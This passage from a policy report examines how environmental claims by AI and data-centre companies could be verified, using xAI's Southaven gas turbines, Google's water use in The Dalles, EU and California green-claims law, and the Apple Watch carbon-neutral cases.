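| Qiang and colleagues, gas deliveries, mid-July to September | 181–309 |
| WPLN, from xAI's emission data | 456 |
| WPLN, from the Environmental Integrity Project | 549 |
| Gauld and colleagues, satellite, after February | 870 ± 165 |

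The satellite figure is probably too high. Gauld and colleagues calculate that it would mean 0.93 g of NOx per kWh even if every turbine without SCR had run at full power all the time. Tests on similar turbines at another site measured 0.36 and 0.38 g. The correction factor comes from remote power stations and may not suit a city, but even without it the satellite estimate would be 489 kg, more than twice the engineering estimate. The lower estimates are also uncertain because they assume that the Southaven turbines perform as well as tested ones. Continuous NOx monitors on each chimney would settle the matter, but the temporary turbines don't have them.

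Gauld and colleagues also report that emissions were about 19 times the level expected under the permit. That ratio compares the temporary fleet with the cleaner plant meant to replace it, so it doesn't measure how far xAI exceeded a limit. They add that their method couldn't detect emissions at the permitted level. A data centre may therefore be burning gas even if a satellite detects no emissions over it.

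The choice of statistic can also mislead. In 2025 *TIME* published an analysis of satellite data around Colossus 1. The Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline cites that analysis for a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide, while Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis* cites a rise of about 79% in peak concentrations. Both figures can be correct, because a few days of high concentrations have little effect on an average.

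Net-positive claims leave out this kind of harm. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the Southaven fleet causes about four premature deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the fleet. About 116,000 people live where nitrogen dioxide rose most, and the nearest official monitor with recent data is 25 km away. A company could remove from the air all the carbon dioxide it emits without reducing the harm to these people.

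### The carbon in on-site gas

Nitrogen dioxide shows that turbines are running but is a poor guide to their carbon emissions, because selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes NOx but not carbon dioxide. Permits are more useful for estimating carbon emissions. Oil & Gas Watch's *Elon Musk's xAI plans massive power plant south of Memphis for supercomputer* (2026) reports that the permanent plant could generate 1,240 MW and emit over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If those are American short tons, that is about 5.4 million tonnes, or 0.5 tonnes per MWh at full output. A permit application gives the most a plant could emit, and plants usually emit less.

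The Southern Environmental Law Center told WPLN to expect emissions of 7 to 8 million tons a year from the 59 temporary turbines if they ran full time. They probably didn't run full time, because they could generate 1.4 gigawatts and Gauld and colleagues put the computing demand of Colossus 2 at nearly 1 gigawatt. At the lawyers' emission rate, supplying 1 gigawatt all year would emit roughly 4.5 to 5.2 Mt. That is well above Microsoft's market-based emissions figure for all the electricity it buys worldwide, but less than half its location-based figure. Data on gas deliveries would give a better estimate than either calculation, because the carbon dioxide from burning a given amount of gas hardly depends on the turbine.

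When a data centre uses on-site gas, how far clean-power contracts can lower its owner's reported emissions also depends on who runs the turbines. The data centre that uses 1.3 million MWh a year reports 40,000 tonnes of market-based emissions with its wind contract and separate certificates. If its owner disconnects it from the grid and runs its own turbines at 0.5 tonnes per MWh, it emits 650,000 tonnes, which count as scope 1 and can't be reduced with energy certificates. If another company runs the same turbines next door, the emissions move to the data centre owner's scope 2, and certificates may lower the market-based figure. In either case, the data centre's owner could buy 1.3 million MWh of wind power elsewhere and advertise that it matches all its electricity with renewables.

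Ownership can be hard to establish. MZX Tech operates the Southaven site, but much of the equipment comes from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a leasing company that also has a joint venture with MZX Tech. The GHG Protocol lets companies draw their boundaries by control or by share of ownership, so a joint venture's emissions can be assigned to one partner or split between them. Qiang and colleagues found the contract terms in Solaris's filings with the US securities regulator. The contract for this data centre has an initial term of seven years, and Solaris depreciates its turbines over 25 years, which is hard to reconcile with the state's view that the equipment is temporary.

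Southaven is an extreme case of a common practice. According to Global Energy Monitor figures cited by Qiang and colleagues, the gas capacity in development in the US to directly power data centres nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. Nearly half of the proposed equipment is simple turbines and piston engines, which are less efficient. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data-centre projects, found that gas supplies roughly 75% of the power that developers are building specifically for data centres. According to its report, which Floodlight quotes, nearly every project also mentions renewables, hydrogen or nuclear in its publicity. The renewables aren't due until 2028 or later.

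Trackers mostly count announcements, and developers often announce projects they never build. The 189 gigawatts is about eight times the average power that all American data centres used in 2024, so most of it is unlikely to be built. But if a tenth were built and ran 70% of the time at 0.4 tonnes per MWh, it would emit about 46 Mt a year, roughly a third of the latest combined market-based footprints of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

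### A town's water bills

Public records requests have also led to the release of figures that a company preferred to keep private. Google has run data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, since 2006. In 2021 the newspaper *The Oregonian* asked the city how much water the data centres used. The city refused to say, arguing that the figure was a trade secret, and sued to keep it private after the local district attorney ordered its release. The two sides settled in December 2022.

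The records showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons of water in The Dalles in 2021, nearly three times as much as five years earlier and more than a quarter of the city's total. That is only about 3% of the 10.9 billion gallons that Google consumed worldwide in 2025. Readers could not have worked out Google's share of the city's water use from the company total, or the company total from the city's bills.

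Google now publishes water use by location, so the dispute probably led to more disclosure than the one number it released. A city's water bills leave out water from a company's private wells, and they record how much water the company withdraws from the pipes, not how much it consumes. Getting the bills also depends on somebody asking for them. A newspaper may get nothing where a council has signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer, or where a utility is privately owned and exempt from public-records law.

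### What governments collect

The European Union has made the most systematic attempt to collect environmental data on data centres. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use, reused heat and renewable energy to a European database every year. The first reports were due in September 2024. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

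The database has two weaknesses as a check on company claims. The first is that many operators didn't file, and returns in the first round covered well under half of the data centres the European Commission expected. Its totals are therefore too low, and its averages may make the industry look better than it is, since operators with good records and efficient buildings are probably more likely to file. The second is that the public sees only totals and averages for countries and for the EU, while the returns of individual sites are confidential. Microsoft's voluntary fact sheet, which gives electricity and water use for its own data centres in Dublin, is more useful to an outsider than the official register.

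The United States has no equivalent. In 2024 the federal Energy Information Administration tried to require cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, but withdrew the survey after the industry sued. In 2026 it began surveying data centres, starting with pilots. For now, national figures come from researchers' models. Qiang and colleagues cite studies estimating that data centres used about 4.7% of American electricity in 2024 and will use between 9.5% and 15.3% in 2030.

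American power stations are among the best-documented polluters in the world. Large ones have meters in their chimneys and report hourly emissions to the EPA, and Gauld and colleagues used these data to calibrate their satellite estimates. None of this reporting applied to the temporary turbines at Southaven, although their capacity rivalled that of the largest power stations in the state. Mississippi's draft plan, which projects the county's smog-forming emissions to 2036, also omits them.

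Records of single sites can be available much sooner than company reports. Neighbours complained about noise in Southaven in November 2025, and the satellite estimates begin that December. Gauld and colleagues published in August 2026, with data up to the middle of that month. Deloitte signed its review of Microsoft's emissions in July 2026, just over a year after the period it covers ended. Official data can take even longer. When WPLN compared the turbines with the region's coal plants in July 2026, the EPA's latest greenhouse gas figures for those plants were for 2023.

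## What credible verification would require

Permits and satellite images can show that a company is burning gas, but not that it removes more carbon than it emits. A company that claims this must supply the proof itself, and in most places it can legally decide what counts as proof. The European Union limited that freedom on 27 September 2026, when new rules on environmental claims began to apply to anyone selling to consumers there.

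### Consumer law in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) amends an older law against unfair selling. It bans some claims outright, while others are unlawful only if they would probably lead an average consumer to make a different decision.

EU law now bans traders outright from relying on carbon credits to claim that a good or service has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) gives the example of an airline that calls a flight climate neutral because it pays for reforestation. An AI company that sold a "carbon-neutral" chatbot subscription based on forest credits would break the same rule, however good the credits were. It could make the claim only if the service's own life-cycle climate impact, from making the chips to generating the answers, were zero.

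This ban doesn't cover claims about a whole company, but other parts of the directive do. "Carbon neutral" on its own counts as a generic claim, which a trader can use only with recognised excellent environmental performance, such as an official ecolabel, unless the claim is explained clearly and prominently beside it. Traders also can't make a claim about their entire business that is true of only part of it. Google published two versions of its neutrality claim in 2020, and the one limited to "our operations" would be much easier to defend today.

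The rule applies less clearly to claims about renewable electricity. For example, the directive forbids a trader from giving the impression that it uses only renewable energy when several of its facilities still use fossil fuels. Alphabet and Amazon say they "match" 100% of their electricity with renewable energy, which is accurate as an annual total. But contracts and renewable power on the local grid covered only 15% of Alphabet's electricity in Asia-Pacific, and many consumers probably take the claim to mean that the machines run on wind and solar power.

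Pledges about the future, including company-wide ones, face a stricter test. If Microsoft told European consumers that it will be carbon negative by 2030, it would need a detailed, realistic public plan with measurable targets, dates and resources. An independent expert would have to check the plan regularly, which the Commission suggests means every year or two, and consumers would have to be able to read the findings. The companies' present assurance statements don't cover progress against goals, so they wouldn't be enough on their own.

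Valk (2026), in *EU tightens rules on forward-looking environmental claims*, argues that limited assurance by an auditor might well satisfy the directive's requirement for an expert check. Valk works at De Brauw, a law firm that advises companies, and this reading would spare them a second audit. But an accountant who reviews last year's emissions learns little about whether next year's plan is realistic. If courts accept Valk's reading, the expert check will add much less than the directive seems to promise.

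The rules also cover only what companies tell consumers. They usually don't cover annual reports for investors or sales pitches to the businesses that rent most cloud computing. Valk thinks they may cover an "About us" page if it addresses consumers. Microsoft could therefore repeat its pledge to shareholders without the expert check, but would probably need the check to repeat it in an Xbox advertisement.

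National authorities enforce the law. In Ireland, where Microsoft, Google and Meta have their European headquarters, the Department of Enterprise names the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission as the enforcer. A separate proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have required companies to get environmental claims verified before using them. The European Commission cancelled a round of negotiations on it in June 2025, according to Carbon Direct's *Green Claims Directive*, and support for it has weakened.

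### One watch in two courts

Courts began testing such claims before the new rules applied. In August 2025 a Frankfurt court barred Apple from advertising its watches in Germany as carbon neutral. According to Pohlmann & Company's *Greenwashing allegations*, Apple had argued that it avoided most of the emissions from making and shipping the watches and offset only a "small remainder". The offsets came from eucalyptus plantations on leased land in Paraguay.

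A German court rejected Apple's CO2-neutral claim for the Apple Watch because the leases on 75% of the land used for compensation were not secure beyond 2029 and Apple couldn't guarantee that the owners would renew them, according to Insurance Journal's *Apple Watch Not a 'CO2-Neutral Product,' German Court Finds* (2025). Trellis reports that the court expected consumers, with the Paris Agreement in mind, to assume that the compensation would last until about 2050. Apple could still appeal when heise online's *Greenwashing accusations with the Watch* reported the ruling.

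The judges could reach this result from the leases alone, without measuring any trees. Insurance Journal reports that Meta and Microsoft have invested in similar projects in Latin America, so anyone checking their claims could start by asking how long the land is secure.

American buyers of the same watches lost their case. They also challenged Apple's claim that its corporate emissions had been carbon neutral since 2020. They used satellite data to argue that four forest projects had earned too many credits, but didn't attribute the analysis to any scientist or expert, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Apple's Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

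The buyers also argued that Apple had retired too few credits. The 70,300 credits it retired for the watches would cover about 8.7 million watches at 8.1 kg each. The buyers estimated that Apple had sold 10.2 million, which would leave about 12,000 tonnes uncovered. But Apple doesn't publish its watch sales, so the buyers had taken a total of 34 million from two websites and assumed that 30% were carbon-neutral models.

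The judge dismissed the case in February 2026 because the buyers hadn't plausibly shown that Apple's claims were false, but did not rule on whether the claims were true. The buyers could have tried again with better evidence but chose not to, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Dib v. Apple Inc*. Another American judge dismissed a suit over "carbon neutral" labels on Evian water, as Katten's *What the Evian 'Carbon-Neutral' Ruling Means for Advertisers* reports.

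The German and American cases differed in the burden of proof as well as in the questions they raised. A trader in the EU should be able to produce evidence for a factual claim. The American buyers had to make their accusation plausible before they could demand Apple's records, which contained the watch sales figures they most needed. If Apple had published those figures, anyone could have checked whether it had retired enough credits.

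Apple also pointed to the Green Guides, in which the US Federal Trade Commission advises companies on environmental marketing. Following them is a defence under California law. Under the guides, sellers of offsets should use sound scientific and accounting methods, not sell the same reduction twice, and disclose if a reduction won't happen for two years or more. But the Commission last revised the guides in 2012, and they don't define "carbon neutral" or "net zero". A company can follow them and still leave most of its footprint out of the claim, as long as it doesn't mislead people about what it counts.

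No court appears to have ruled on a net-positive claim by Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta. Apple also develops AI models, but its cases concerned watches and offices. Meta shareholders have asked for something close to the public plan that European law requires. Their proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asks the company to explain how it will meet its climate commitments as its AI data centres use more energy.

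### What California makes companies disclose

California's AB 1305, in force since 2024, requires a company that claims in the state to be carbon neutral or net zero to publish how it determined that the claim is accurate and how it measures progress. If the company relies on carbon credits, it must also identify the seller, the registry, the project and the method. These disclosures would give researchers much of what they need to find and evaluate a project.

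The law requires a company to disclose whether a third party has verified its claim, but the company can comply by disclosing that nobody has. The maximum penalty of $500,000 is also small for a large company, since Microsoft takes in about that much revenue every minute.

SB 253, California's emissions-reporting law, applies whether or not a company makes any claim. It was meant to add outside assurance in steps, reaching reasonable assurance in 2030. According to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update*, the state postponed the first deadline from August to November 2026. Its regulation took effect only on 12 October, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026).

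The first SB 253 reports will probably contain little new information. Companies may submit data they had already collected, and the state won't penalise incomplete reports made in good faith, according to ISS-Corporate's *California SB 253 Update*. Fenwick's *10 Things Companies Need to Know About California's SB 253* (2026) describes an exception for companies that were neither collecting emissions data nor planning to in December 2024, which may apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies must still report scope 1 and 2 emissions after the federal appeals court's ruling in November, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains. But scope 3 reporting is still on hold, so the reports will leave out most emissions from rented computing.

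### The evidence each claim needs

These laws mostly leave courts and experts to decide what evidence is enough. The table lists the evidence each kind of claim would need and how close any of the companies comes to providing it.

| Claim | Evidence that would be enough | Who holds it | Closest example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% clean power | Electricity use and clean generation for every hour on each grid, plus the age of the plants | Companies, utilities, certificate registries | Google has published hourly scores, without outside review |
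| Carbon neutral or negative | Full footprint by both electricity methods, a public list of retired credits, and later comparisons with similar sites | Companies, suppliers, registries, project developers | Meta's reviewed removal credits, which cover only scopes 1 and 2 |
| Water positive | Water use and measured benefits by river basin and month, plus water used by power stations | Companies, town utilities, farmers, river authorities | Google's reviewed water use by site and Meta's list of projects |
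| AI as a net benefit | The whole footprint of AI, trials of what users do without it, and any increases it causes | Developers, cloud providers, customers | Google's contrail trial, for one product |

For clean power, the calculation is simple once the hourly data exist:

*Hourly match = the smaller of electricity use and clean generation in each hour, added up over the year ÷ total electricity use*

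To show hourly matching, a company needs 8,760 pairs of numbers a year for each grid, giving its electricity use and clean power supply in each hour. An auditor could check them in an ordinary spreadsheet. Suppose the company uses 10 million MWh in North America, with 95% matched by the hour, and 2 million MWh in Asia, with 15% matched. Its overall score is 82%. Under annual matching, it could buy extra wind power in Texas to cover the shortfall and report 100%.

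An hourly score doesn't show that the company caused any clean power to be built. To show this, it would have to publish when it signed each contract and when construction began. If it claims a specific cut in emissions, it should also have outside researchers model the grid with and without its purchases and publish the range of results. A company that claims only to match its electricity use with clean power can skip the modelling.

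For carbon claims, the company should publish a list of projects, the serial number of every credit it has retired, and a map of each project's boundaries. Swinfield and colleagues could compare reference areas only for the 17 projects that had published maps. Publishing the remaining maps would cost developers almost nothing.

The Frankfurt ruling adds a requirement for evidence of how long the carbon will stay stored. Suppose a company retires 100,000 credits from a plantation whose leases resemble those in Paraguay. If the owners don't renew, the company may have to replace 75,000 tonnes. At $200 a tonne for durable removal, that would cost $15 million, which could easily be more than the company paid for the credits. A promise to replace lost carbon is therefore worth little unless the company has set money aside or bought insurance, and an accountant can check both.

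For water, the missing evidence is mostly about place and time. Suppose a data centre withdraws 70 units of water in summer and 30 in the rest of the year, and the company pays for a wetland that returns 20 units in summer and 100 in the rest of the year. The company replaces 120% of its withdrawals over the year, but only 29% in summer. It should also show that the water benefits the river the data centre draws from. River gauges can sometimes detect the effect of a large project. Researchers can also use satellites to estimate evaporation from farmland, which would help them distinguish an irrigation project's real water savings from a mere fall in withdrawals.

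Google's reviewed site figures and Meta's project list each provide a different part of this evidence. If a company published both kinds of data, along with monthly figures and the water used by its power stations, outsiders could test its claim basin by basin.

No company can currently supply the evidence needed to verify a net-positive claim about AI as a whole. The developer knows how often people use a model, the cloud provider knows how much electricity it uses, and only the customer knows what would have happened without it. A customer that uses AI to find oil has little reason to publish the result. Even a thorough developer could verify claims only about particular products, ideally by withholding the product from a random group of users. It should also publish trials that find no saving, because publishing only the successes would make its products look better than they are.

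### Who should do the checking

Reasonable assurance would be most useful for meter readings, fuel purchases and water bills, where accountants can test the underlying records. ISSA 5000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued in 2024, should make the work more consistent. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 and covers both limited and reasonable assurance. It includes requirements on estimates, forward-looking information and data from suppliers, which are the weak points of most environmental accounts.

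ISSA 5000 covers how to check a figure but not what a company should count. An accountant could follow it faithfully and still approve either of two very different figures for Meta's leased assets. Accounting firms in the United States work under their own national standards, so the new standard won't automatically apply to the largest AI companies. Valk notes that the EU has also dropped its plan to make companies move from limited assurance to reasonable assurance, the higher level.

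The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets against scientific pathways, has a net-zero standard that requires a company to cut its emissions by roughly 90% before using removals to neutralise the rest. If Microsoft halved its emissions as planned and removed more than the rest, it would be carbon negative by its own definition but would fall far short of SBTi's standard.

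In its 2025 drafts of a revised standard, SBTi proposed outside assurance of large companies' data, progress checks at the end of each target period, and a gradual move to hourly matching. Deloitte and Ernst & Young exclude goals from their reviews, and these changes would fill part of that gap. But the standard is voluntary. SBTi removed Amazon's commitment from its list in 2023 and Microsoft's net-zero commitment in 2024 after each company missed the deadline for submitting the required targets, and both companies kept advertising their own goals.

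How evaluators are chosen and paid may matter as much as the standard they apply. The best evidence is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

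Large accounting firms have more to lose from a false report than a small laboratory in Gujarat does. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the lottery alone may not explain the result. Still, the method would suit carbon credits and water projects, where the evaluator has to judge what would have happened without the project. A registry could charge a fee on every credit, choose the researchers and publish whatever they find. At ten cents a tonne, the 78 Mt that Microsoft has under contract would raise $7.8 million. Some of that money would have to pay for checks long after the sale, because trees can burn at any time.

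### Objections to stricter proof

Cost is the most common objection. Respondents to the GHG Protocol consultation on electricity accounting warned that even the revised location-based method would need new systems, staff and training. These are real burdens for a company with a few offices, but the objection is much less persuasive for companies that build data centres worth billions of dollars.

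People who raise this objection also tend to confuse proving a claim with achieving it. Matching all of Microsoft's electricity use by the hour would be expensive, but calculating the share that is matched would cost very little by comparison. A company that can't afford to match all of its use can still publish the share it does match, such as 60%.

Commercial secrecy justifies keeping hourly electricity data from the public, because figures for one building could show a competitor when a developer is training a large model and how heavily it uses its chips. It does not justify withholding the data from an auditor, who could publish one score per grid after a few months' delay. Annual totals reveal much less, and Microsoft and Google already publish some of them for individual sites.

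Security raises similar concerns, because data centres are attractive targets for sabotage and details of their power connections, backup generators and cooling supplies could help an attacker. None of the evidence in the table requires publishing those details. Large sites are also hard to keep secret, since journalists can film their turbines with a thermal camera. Defence work may need an exemption, as in the EU's data-centre register, but a company should then leave those sites out of its claim and disclose the omission.

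The most serious objection is that stricter rules will make companies do less and say less. Apple told the American court that letting weakly supported suits proceed would discourage companies from pursuing carbon neutrality. The Environmental Defense Fund filed a brief supporting Apple, as it notes in *Apple Watch carbon neutral court ruling sets guardrails for greenwashing litigation*. Trellis reports that Apple was already planning to drop the "carbon neutral" wording before the European rules took effect.

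Losing neutrality claims would matter little in itself, but companies that drop them might also stop paying for projects. The evidence from AI companies is limited but somewhat reassuring. Google and Microsoft both kept signing carbon removal contracts after they gave up their neutrality claims. However, both still had 2030 goals to meet, so their purchases may not show what a company would do with no claim to make.

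A drawback of stricter rules on claims is that they apply only to companies that make claims, so Meta has to defend its pledge but the rules don't affect xAI, which has made none. Rules like the EU's therefore work best alongside disclosure laws such as SB 253, which require companies to publish their emissions whether or not they make environmental claims. The court's suspension of scope 3 reporting weakens this combination most for developers that rent their computing.

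### Contributing without claiming to be neutral

A company can also report the environmental projects it pays for without subtracting them from its footprint, which is usually called a contribution claim. The EU directive expressly allows companies to advertise investments in carbon credit projects if the advertising isn't misleading. The Council of the EU added separate definitions of "contribution claim" and "offset claim" to its draft of the Green Claims Directive.

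The hypothetical cloud company from the start of this report would say that it emitted 100 units, or 70 after counting its clean-power contracts. It would separately report that it had paid for three units of removal and for a forest project expected to avoid nine. If the landowners never meant to fell their trees, the estimate of nine would be wrong, but the company's reported emissions would still be right. If the company had instead claimed to be neutral, the same mistake would make that claim false.

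Contribution claims would also change which projects are worth buying. Suppose two companies each emit 1 Mt and spend $4 million on credits at hypothetical prices, and only a quarter of the forest credits are real, the typical share in Swinfield and colleagues' evaluations.

| | Forest protection | Durable removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per credit | $4 | $200 |
| Credits bought | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
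| Share of emissions cancelled on paper | 100% | 2% |
| Real benefit (tonnes) | 250,000 | 20,000 |

The company that chose forest protection would be wrong to call itself neutral, because 750,000 of its credits are worthless. Yet it has prevented far more emissions for the same money, although a fire or a new landowner could undo some of the benefit. If it reported a $4 million contribution instead, it could keep funding the forest without claiming to have cancelled its emissions.

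Contribution claims are weak because they don't require a company to spend any set amount. A company that calls itself neutral has to buy a credit for every tonne it counts, while one that claims only to contribute could pay for ten trees and advertise them. Publishing the amount spent per tonne emitted would help readers judge these claims. Both companies in the example spend $4 a tonne, and the same figure would show how little a company was contributing if it spent only a cent.

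The same approach would suit many water projects, such as Meta's tanks and plumbing for Navajo families. If Meta reported that project as a contribution, it would not need to credit any gallons of water. It could report what it spent and how many homes now have a tap.
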